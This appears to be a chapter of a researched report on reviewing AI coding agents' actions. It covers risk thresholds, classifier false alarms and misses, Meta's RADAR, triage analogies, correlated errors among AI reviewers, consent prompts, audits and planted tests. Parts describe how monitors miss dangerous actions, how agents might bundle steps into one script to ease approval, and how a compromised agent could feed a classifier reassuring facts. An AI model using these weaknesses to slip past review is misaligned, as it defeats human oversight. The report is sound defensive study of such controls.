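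Automated reviewers shorten the queue for humans by handling most requests. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed a decision, which would have taken the engineer in this example 36 hours.

### When a review is worth its cost

The earlier example of a user deciding whether to check a branch deletion compared the expected harm with the cost of the check, as if checking always caught the mistake. Reviewers miss some, so the rule needs another term. Let *p* be the chance that an action does harm, *L* the loss if it does, *h* the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and *c* the cost of the review. A review then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *h* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

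*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose deleting a shared branch by mistake would cost £2,000 in repeated work, and the reviewer would catch half of such mistakes. A £5 review is then worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.5%. If a long queue raises the cost of a review to £15 in time and delay, the threshold rises to 1.5%. For an action that could lose only £40, a £5 review is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 25%.

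The cost *c* includes the reviewer's time, the agent's delay, the delay to other requests in the queue, and the occasional refusal of an action that was fine.

The computer scientist C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters. Chow's "reject option" lets the machine pass a character on for other handling instead of naming it. If a correct reading carries no penalty, the machine should reject a character whenever its chance of error exceeds the penalty for rejecting divided by the penalty for an error. This is the rule above with *h* equal to 1. *Act or Escalate?* uses a formula of the same form to determine when an agent should ask a human.

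Chow's threshold stays fixed because each rejection carries the same penalty, however many there are. When people review agents' actions, *c* rises as more requests lengthen the queue, and *h* falls as reviewers' attention and trust decline. Both changes raise the level of risk at which a review is worthwhile.

### Choosing a value for an unknown risk

The rule needs a value for *p*, but the classifier doesn't have a reliable one for an unfamiliar action. Failing closed means using a high estimate in that case.

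Suppose an agent calls a new tool, and calls with more than a 1% chance of harm go to review. The tool probably resembles the ones the agent already uses, for which the chance of harm is 0.1%. But there is a one-in-five chance that it deletes things, which would raise the chance of harm to 10%. A classifier that considers only the more likely case would let the call run. Averaging the two possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, gives about 2.1%, so the call should go to review. Much of the case for a cautious default is this kind of averaging, because a modest chance of a large risk raises the average.

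If the chance that the tool deletes things is only one in 20, the average is about 0.6%, which is below the threshold. A fail-closed classifier would use the 10% figure and escalate anyway. For that single call, the delay from review outweighs the harm it is expected to prevent. The review may still be worthwhile if the team stores the reviewer's answer for later calls.

Giving unknown actions a high risk estimate also affects the order of the review queue. If they all get the highest possible score, a hundred unfamiliar but harmless calls can end up ahead of a deletion with a known 5% chance of harm. The estimate only has to be high enough to trigger a review, so unknown actions can rank below dangers the classifier has recognised.

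### How reviewing fewer actions can stop more harm

Suppose 1,000 actions include ten harmful ones, and the classifier ranks nine of those ten among the riskiest 100. A reviewer who checks only those 100 and stops 60% of the harmful actions among them prevents 5.4 on average. If the same reviewer has to check all 1,000 and the share stopped drops to 15%, the average is 1.5. The extra 900 reviews cover one more harmful action, but the reviewer stops about four fewer overall.

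The drop in *h* to 0.15 is an assumption, although 0.15 is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. Reviewing everything would be better if *h* stayed above 0.54, or if the classifier ranked actions badly. For example, if the 100 actions it ranked riskiest included only two of the harmful ones, reviewing only those 100 would stop 1.2 harmful actions, while reviewing everything would stop 1.5.

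So a team can't choose a threshold from the classifier's error rates alone. It also needs to know how *h* changes as the queue grows, which it can measure only by planting known dangerous actions among the requests at different volumes.

### Risk thresholds for code changes at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes to the company's code can go live without a person reading them first. In one year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. In the queue example, a 51% rise would take an engineer from 14 requests an hour, with a ten-minute wait, to just over 21 an hour, and the backlog would never clear.

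An AI-written change normally has to pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude some kinds of code, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law, and changes from automated sources that Meta hasn't approved for the scheme. A machine-learning model then gives the change a risk score, based mainly on how likely it is to cause an incident in Meta's live systems. Finally, a language model reads the code and approves it only if every edit falls into a listed safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

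RADAR fails closed because a change that fails at any layer goes to a person. Even an approved change waits for a set period before it goes live, and a person can still reject it during that time.

The threshold on the risk score depends on where the change came from.

| Source of the change | Default threshold on the risk score |
|---|---|
| **A human programmer** | The safest 5% qualify |
| **An AI source without special approval** | The safest 20% qualify |
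| **An AI "runbook" with a good safety record** | The safest 50% qualify |
| **A fixed transformation that involves no AI** | None, because Meta vets the transformation once |

A runbook is a stored set of instructions for one type of edit. To qualify, it needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can make in a day. An unfamiliar source therefore starts with a strict threshold and can move to a looser one after building a good record, much as a new type of medical device can leave the highest class. Human programmers probably face the strictest threshold because they can change anything, while a runbook repeats one narrow kind of edit. For human programmers, RADAR also has an intermediate outcome, in which the change goes live at once and a person reviews it afterwards.

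Parts of the company can replace these defaults with their own. One has relaxed the threshold for automated sources so far that the risk score effectively no longer stops anything, which leaves the decision to the language model and the fixed rules.

Meta once relaxed a threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that the safest half of changes qualified instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.3%. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the threshold increased automation without making the code less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their safety figures combine all 535,290 changes that RADAR has reviewed, which could hide a rise in incidents after the threshold was relaxed.

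### Why a low incident rate doesn't show that skipping review is safe

The changes that RADAR reviewed had one third the reversal rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. But RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they would have had a low incident rate under any kind of review.

Selection alone can create a large gap in incident rates between flagged and unflagged changes. In the paper's example, a risk score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth that of the flagged group, even if every change received the same review. A stricter cut-off, combined with rules that exclude sensitive code, could widen the gap much further.

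We therefore can't tell from the figure of one fiftieth whether human review of these changes is useful. If human review would have cut their incident rate to one hundredth of the usual rate, skipping it doubled their incidents. A fair test would send a random share of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers anyway, then compare incident rates between the two groups.

The incident rate is also hard to interpret because its denominator includes all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, and RADAR put only 331,720 of them into the codebase. The rest include changes that it passed to people, who may have caught problems in them.

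A footnote in the paper more directly addresses what review would have added. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. They made that judgement in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

The RADAR paper's figures for speed have similar problems. It reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would already bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people take 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would be a cut of about 77%, or that they take 3.3 times as long, which would be a cut of about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% cut in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare simple changes with harder ones, which would take longer to review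 under any system.

### Targets for both errors in trauma care

Emergency medicine sets explicit targets for both misses and false alarms. Ambulance crews must decide whether to take an injured person to a specialised trauma centre. Under-triage is taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage is taking a patient with lesser injuries to a trauma centre unnecessarily.

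*National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the American targets as at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. The under-triage limit is stricter because under-triage is associated with more deaths, while over-triage mainly wastes resources. If 100 of 1,000 injured patients are seriously hurt, the targets allow five misses and 315 false alarms, or 63 false alarms for each miss.

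Actual triage is much less cautious than that. Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. Over-triage was within its limit, but under-triage was far above its own. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets the under-triage limits while keeping over-triage acceptable. Crews at the roadside lack information they would need to meet the targets, and serious injuries in older people are especially easy to miss.

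The July 2025 revision of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to audit both over-triage (calling out a trauma team unnecessarily) and under-triage (failing to call one out when it was needed). A team that runs AI agents could likewise audit both unnecessary and missed heavy reviews, so that it doesn't reduce one error by increasing the other without noticing.

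Any estimate of the delay a cautious default causes would have to define its error rates carefully. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario and found that 63.5% of the seriously injured went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Over-triage affected 12.3% of patients with minor injuries, which is the false-positive rate. But 52.9% of the patients who arrived directly at trauma centres had minor injuries, which is the share of alarms that were false.

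New guidelines in Ontario were associated with an immediate 15.2% fall in the rate of under-triage, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. A threshold that works at first may stop working if nobody monitors it.

### Judging each trigger separately

Norway's goals for trauma triage are under 5% under-triage and under 50% over-triage, where over-triage is the share of trauma-team call-outs that turn out to be unnecessary. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* (Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner, 2026) tested the national criteria on 2,508 patients at a hospital in Bergen. The criteria missed both goals, with 11.5% under-triage and 81.1% over-triage.

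Moving a single threshold can't fix both rates when both are too high, because lowering one raises the other. Replacing weak triggers with stronger ones can lower both. Buljo and colleagues report what would have happened if the hospital had changed particular criteria.

| Group of criteria | Patients for whom it was the most important criterion met | Severely injured among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause of injury, other than falls** (mostly vehicle crashes) | 257 | 2 |
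| **Patient factors** (such as age over 60 or use of blood thinners) | 256 | 33 |

Meeting a criterion in the top row triggers a team call-out, but patient factors alone do not. If patient factors triggered call-outs instead, the number of call-outs would be almost unchanged, but the criteria would identify 31 more severely injured patients, and under-triage would fall from 11.5% to about 3.4%. In the threshold rule, *p* is about 13% for patient factors and below 1% for the vehicle crashes and other causes.

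The real gain would be smaller, because the hospital's registry omits many people with minor injuries who never had a trauma team. A rule based on age would therefore call the team for many more than 256 patients. Another Norwegian hospital's over-triage rose when patient factors alone were enough to call the team. But the method applies well to agents. A team that reviews agent actions can count how many harmful actions each trigger has caught per hundred reviews, and remove the triggers that catch almost none, unless the rare harm they prevent is very large.

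False alarms can also harm people unconnected to the original case. Buljo and colleagues cite a study in which heart patients had more cardiovascular events within 30 days if they arrived while the hospital's trauma team was on a call-out. Similarly, a team's only reviewer can rush the review of a dangerous action because harmless ones also need reviewing.

### Triage in emergency departments

Nurses in emergency departments face a broader version of the problem because they have to rank everyone who comes in. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from I (most urgent) to V (least urgent). *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the assigned levels with the care patients went on to need in 5,315,176 visits to 21 Californian hospitals.

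Under-triage occurred in 3.3% of visits and over-triage in 28.9%. Over-triage was nearly nine times as common, which suggests a cautious system, but under-triage was rare mostly because few visitors are critically ill. The triage index identified only 66% of the critically ill patients. An agent's classifier could similarly mishandle very few actions overall while missing a large share of the dangerous ones.

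Nurses placed 61% of visits in level III, the middle level. Some of those patients belonged there, but putting most patients in one level does little to help staff decide whom to see first.

The study classified triage errors using what happened to patients later, which nurses couldn't know at the time, so a patient who seemed stable on arrival and then got worse could count as an error. Rates also varied between hospitals by a factor of 3 for under-triage and 2.5 for over-triage, although all 21 used the same index. Some of that variation may come from differences in their patients, but written criteria evidently leave a lot to local practice.

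### Formal approval of software changes

Many software companies require a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote a change, to approve it before it goes live. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, summarises its research on this practice in *Streamlining change approval*. It found that outside approval slowed delivery, and found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

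DORA's explanation is that when approval is slow, teams save up their work and release it in larger batches, which are more likely to go wrong and do more damage when they do. Its data supported this. An agent could respond similarly to a slow queue by putting thirty steps into one script and requesting approval once. The reviewer would have fewer requests, but each script would be harder to judge and could do more damage.

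DORA also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then can't focus on the changes that need close attention. It recommends peer review, automated tests, and early detection of high-risk changes so that they get extra scrutiny.

Correlations between companies don't establish that external approval is worse than having no approval process at all. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws that conclusion from such correlations, and Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes it. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after their systems have become unstable. Companies with unreliable software would then be more likely to have an approval board, so a comparison between companies could miss any failures the boards prevent.

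*The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, links effective change management to much better availability, but found no correlation between failure rates and sending every change to a board regardless of risk. Together, these findings are evidence against blanket review by people far from the work, but only weak evidence against holding a few risky changes for someone who understands them.

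### How much time auto mode saves

If a cautious default delays work, removing most of the prompts should reduce the delay. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It doesn't describe any adjustment for differences between these users and others. Programmers who adopt a new mode early may already be the heaviest users of agents, or have projects that suit long unattended runs, and either would raise their output even without auto mode. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or value.

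Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This measures what auto mode changes more directly, but it isn't a ninefold saving of time, because the saving depends on how long each prompt would have waited for an answer. Removing prompts saves only seconds each if the user would have answered them right away, but much more if nobody is there to answer. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting after it had run until 5 a.m. Users may also give auto mode longer tasks because they expect fewer interruptions, which would lengthen the intervals further.

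At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. False alarms alone could produce this figure, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, as in Anthropic's March test, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial even when the agent does nothing dangerous. Someone would have to read the denials to find out how many were correct.

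Vorwerck's customers are satisfied users whom Anthropic chose to feature, so their experience doesn't show what a typical team would gain. Their habits are still informative because several of them set different thresholds for different work. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. He weighed the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, in effect comparing *c* with *L*. The manual check is worth the time only if *h* is also high, which is more likely for an engineer who reads a few important commands than for one who has already approved fifty that day.

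## What cuts false alarms without letting uncertain actions through?

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce false alarms without adding misses, a team has to change something else, such as what the agent can access, what information the classifier gets, or how much damage a mistake can do.

### Narrower permissions and precise rules

OpenAI recommends that Codex users widen the sandbox slightly and write precise rules. Both changes leave fewer actions for the reviewer to judge. For example, if an agent keeps asking to write temporary files to a scratch folder, the user can add that one folder to the sandbox. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, so users can check which requests recur before they write a rule.

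These rules match a command's wording, which is a poor guide to its effect. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of file misuse, and in 52 of them a filter had judged a command by its text. A filter that blocks the usual deletion command misses the many other ways to delete a file, and an ordinary build command can run a malicious package that reads the user's login keys. Sandboxes were a poor fit in another 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off.

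Rules about files don't depend on how a command is worded. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for agents that checks each attempt to open a file, whatever command makes it. If no rule determines whether to allow the attempt, YoloFS prompts the user, who can turn the answer into a rule. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of tasks either way. A program answered every prompt with "allow", so the test measured how often users would be interrupted, not whether they would have answered well.

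### Facts fetched before the decision

Some doubtful cases depend on a fact that a program could look up. For example, the command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last saved version, which is harmless if nothing has changed since then but destroys work if something has. Without checking for changes, a fail-closed classifier has to block the command every time. If a program checks first, the classifier can allow the command when there are no changes and block it otherwise, which removes a false alarm without adding a miss.

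Claude Code now gives its classifier this fact. According to Anthropic, it also checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another.

The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7% between Apollo Research's two rounds of synthetic attacks, and these additions were the main change between rounds. Anthropic added explicit rules about handling data at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the fetched facts.

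Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the new version. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a classifier that simply blocks more.

Some evidence from a related task suggests that context can reduce both false alarms and missed problems. OpenAI found that when its automated code reviewer could search the whole repository and run the code, it caught more real faults and a smaller share of its reports were false alarms. But that reviewer checks finished code, where a few minutes of investigation is more practical than it is before every command.

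Fetching helps only with questions that somebody anticipated. The answer can also go out of date, for instance if a colleague makes a repository public just after the check. It has to come from a source the agent can't edit, because an agent under an attacker's influence could otherwise supply a reassuring answer itself.

### Changes that users can undo

A team can let more uncertain actions run if it can easily reverse mistakes. For example, an agent can save an email as a draft and need approval only when somebody wants to send it. Recovery is much less reliable when nobody has planned for it. Of the reports whose outcomes Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved data that was partly or wholly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

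YoloFS stages file changes so they can be undone. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store and shows the agent the result, but leaves the real file unchanged. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists what the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can apply the changes to the real files.

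The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in one task, by asking the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it assumed the damage was a normal part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original.

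Those three changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part, so the test doesn't show that anyone would have. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to notice. After a long session on a real project, the user would have one large batch of changes to review and the same temptation to approve it without reading.

Staging can't protect a secret once the agent has read it, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file and denies access if nobody answers in time. Staging also doesn't cover emails, payments or anything else outside the filesystem.

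Undoing a change can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into five classes of reversibility, points out that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. An undo procedure should therefore check whether anyone has changed the file since. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates true reversal from compensation, such as sending a cancellation note after an order. Its software marks actions like completed payments as irreversible, so that users don't rely on an undo button that can't restore the original state.

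### Delayed execution with a veto

Another option is to schedule the action to run later unless someone objects. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of an interruption.

The delay has to be long enough for an objection to take effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example on a blockchain, a shared record that grows by one block of transactions at a time. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that can't run for 64 blocks. Five blocks later, its owner withdraws the agent's right to trade. The withdrawal takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect by block 25 and the trade fails. A withdrawal at block 50 would become final at about block 70, after the trade could run. The owner therefore has about 44 blocks to notice the problem and decide.

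A veto fails open, because the action runs if nobody is watching. The system in *Right to History* (2026) instead holds the action and counts a timeout as a rejection. If a person approves, it checks the agent's permissions again, since they may have changed during the wait. Holding actions is safer when their risk is unknown, but it brings back the queue that the veto was supposed to avoid.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies*, most preferred automation that waits for their consent. They were more willing to let it act by default, with the option to intervene, when the task was less critical, but also when they were busy or short of time. In an experiment, *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flew simulated descents in which the automation proposed actions that conflicted with the instructions or with the flight's goals. The pilots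 often failed to notice the conflict and so didn't stop the action, especially under time pressure.

So people may prefer a veto when they are least likely to use it. The experiment tested consent, not a veto, but missing a conflict would be at least as dangerous under a veto, because the action goes through unless someone stops it.

### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut down equipment when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Such a system can fail to trip when it should (a miss) or trip when nothing is wrong (a spurious trip). Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that frequent spurious trips lead operators to distrust the system and bypass it, much as users of coding agents turn off the agents' prompts.

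Engineers reduce these errors by installing several sensors and combining their signals by vote. In a one-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut the plant down. Two-of-two requires a shutdown signal from both, and two-of-three requires one from any two.

Let *λ* be the rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would stop it from tripping, and *T* the time between the tests that reveal them. A fault goes undetected for half the interval on average, so the probability that a single sensor is out of action when needed is about *λT*/2. A one-of-two system fails only if both sensors are faulty. The probability of that is about (*λt*)² at time *t* after a test, which averages (*λT*)²/3 over the interval. A two-of-three system fails if both sensors in any of its three pairs are faulty, so it is three times as likely to fail as a one-of-two system.

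Suppose each sensor gives false signals at a rate *s*, and each false signal lasts an average time *d* before someone repairs the sensor. Two-of-two trips falsely only if one sensor gives a false signal while the other is still giving one, which happens at a rate of 2*s*²*d*.

The table applies these formulas to an example in the refining magazine PTQ (2024). A single sensor has a 1% chance of failing to trip and gives one false signal per century. Setting *d* to half a year reproduces the magazine's figures.

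| Arrangement | Probability of failing to trip | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| **One sensor** | *λT*/2 = 0.01 | *s* = 0.01 |
| **One of two** | (*λT*)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2*s* = 0.02 |
| **Two of two** | *λT* = 0.02 | 2*s*²*d* = 0.0001 |
| **Two of three** | (*λT*)² = 0.0004 | 6*s*²*d* = 0.0003 |

With two sensors, an engineer can reduce either missed trips or spurious trips, but the other error doubles. Adding a third sensor and requiring at least two to signal a trip reduces both. This two-of-three arrangement is 25 times less likely than a single sensor to fail to trip, and has about 33 times fewer spurious trips.

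### Reviewers that fail together

Those gains depend on the sensors failing independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that a shared cause can undo the benefit of extra sensors. For example, two pressure sensors might freeze on the same night or share a calibration error.

The usual way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction *β* of faults affects every sensor at once. The probability that a one-of-two system fails to trip then becomes

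((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2.

The second term is the single-sensor formula applied to the shared faults. If *β* is 10%, the probability in the example rises from 0.00013 to about 0.0011, nearly all of it from shared faults. The second sensor now makes the system nine times safer instead of 75 times. Spurious trips in the two-of-two arrangement increase about elevenfold for the same reason. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the international safety standard's fuller formulas, which also cover faults that the equipment detects itself.

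AI reviewers can vote in the same way. Auto mode's classifier is in effect a two-of-two system, since it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Adding the second stage cut false alarms but increased misses. Jing and colleagues required two models to approve each request, which made theirs a one-of-two system because either model could block a request. This prevented one wrong approval but rejected 171 more lawful requests.

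Two models can share far more than two sensors do, including training data and blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much models' errors overlap in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having models judge which of two answers was better. They made ten judges by giving each of five small models two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Their votes carried about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges, according to the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation.

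Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors were about as similar as those of three models from Google, so choosing models from different companies helped little.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of an agent's dangerous actions, and the system blocks an action if either objects. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get through, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 6% do. The second reviewer then catches about 40% of the first one's misses instead of 90%. The true correlation could be higher or lower when reviewers judge commands rather than answers.

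Other studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, while sending every disagreement to review would keep it but require many more reviews.

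Less similar reviewers share fewer mistakes. In the study of judges, leading models and small open ones made almost unrelated errors (correlation 0.07). But a majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models were much weaker. Pairing a model with a sandbox or a fixed rule may work better, since neither will misread the user's intentions as a second model might.

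A human reviewer's errors aren't necessarily independent of the classifier's either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed, but they stopped only six. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

### Prompts that show the consequence

A better approval prompt can help people refuse the right requests, though it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Hossain and colleagues, who built the monitor that traced the supplier report to its raw invoice rows, also tested a way to show people that evidence. Their Cumulative Consent Ledger quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action awaiting approval. One sentence above the buttons states the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would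 go to the auditor. The screen shows no verdict, but the reviewer can open the events behind that sentence.

In the study, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts and judged six harmless and six forbidden requests.

| Prompt | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description of the action** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
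| **The same with exact details, such as the recipient** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| **Details, the user's restriction and a full log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| **Cumulative Consent Ledger** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger more than halved the rate of unsafe approvals compared with the plain prompt, but most of the improvement came simply from giving people the information. The full log lists the same facts in chronological order. After adjustment, the approval rate for forbidden requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided somewhat faster with it.

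With either prompt, people approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a file that passed through several versions.

The better prompts also made people refuse more legitimate requests. This matters more in ordinary work, where few requests are forbidden, than in the study, where half were. If a reviewer gets 1,000 requests and ten are forbidden, switching from the plain prompt to the ledger would prevent about three unsafe approvals and add about 58 mistaken refusals, at the study's rates. At the median times, the reviews would take about nine hours instead of four and a half. The ledger is worth using for actions that could do serious harm, but not for every file edit.

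The volunteers were unpaid and had no stake in the outcome, and they might pay less attention to the ledger after seeing it repeatedly, as happens with other prompts. Every summary they saw was correct. In real use, the ledger depends on the monitor behind it, and a confidently worded summary that omits the raw invoice rows could mislead people more than a plain prompt would. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice such an error.

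### Auditing the actions nobody reviewed

A team can find its false alarms in the log of refusals. To estimate how many actions wrongly skipped review, it can carefully examine a random sample of those classified as low-risk.

Suppose the team examines 300 of these actions and finds none that were dangerous enough to stop. If a share *p* of the whole class were that dangerous, the probability of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. When a sample contains no such actions, the 95% upper bound is about three divided by the sample size.

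In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox without review, so a 1% bound would still allow about 93 dangerous actions. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would have to examine about 3,000 actions without finding a problem. At a minute each, that would take 50 hours instead of five.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every dangerous action. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. However, auditors have an advantage over reviewers because they can see what happened after the action ran.

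A simple random sample of actions would consist mostly of low-risk ones such as folder listings, so a team can learn more from the same effort by sampling each type of action separately and examining more of the types that could do serious damage. Audits matter most where a source has been given a looser threshold because of its clean record, as at Meta, since the record may be clean only because nobody noticed the harm.

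### Planted tests

Audits measure what the classifier misses. To measure what human reviewers miss, a team can plant dangerous requests among the real ones. Airports do this by occasionally adding a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then telling the screener immediately whether they found it. This also makes targets less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones.

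Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these planted-image tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores do reflect the ability to detect real items. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the scores overstate how well they would detect an actual threat.

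One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 of them to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the threat was badly aligned with the other objects in the tray, such as a bomb at an odd angle, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without this clue the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the clue explains only a small part of the screeners' success.

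Measuring one reviewer's performance reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. If an engineer handled 50 approval prompts a day and 2% were planted, that would be one test a day, so 214 tests would take most of a year. A team would learn much sooner how its reviewers perform as a group.

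The tests also became less informative as screeners' scores approached 90%, which left little room for differences between them. The screeners may have improved, or come to recognise images that the airport reused. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images.

This airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. A team testing its reviewers should also plant harmless requests that look alarming and count how many the reviewers refuse. The team should warn them that a planted request doesn't make the rest of the queue safe, since screeners may wrongly assume a bag is clear once the machine reports that it added nothing.

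Planted cases can also test automated classifiers, which can process thousands of them without getting tired. But they are likely to overstate a classifier's accuracy, as they do a screener's. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of synthetic data leaks than of real overeager actions. Cases adapted from real mistakes that people caught late would probably give a more accurate estimate.
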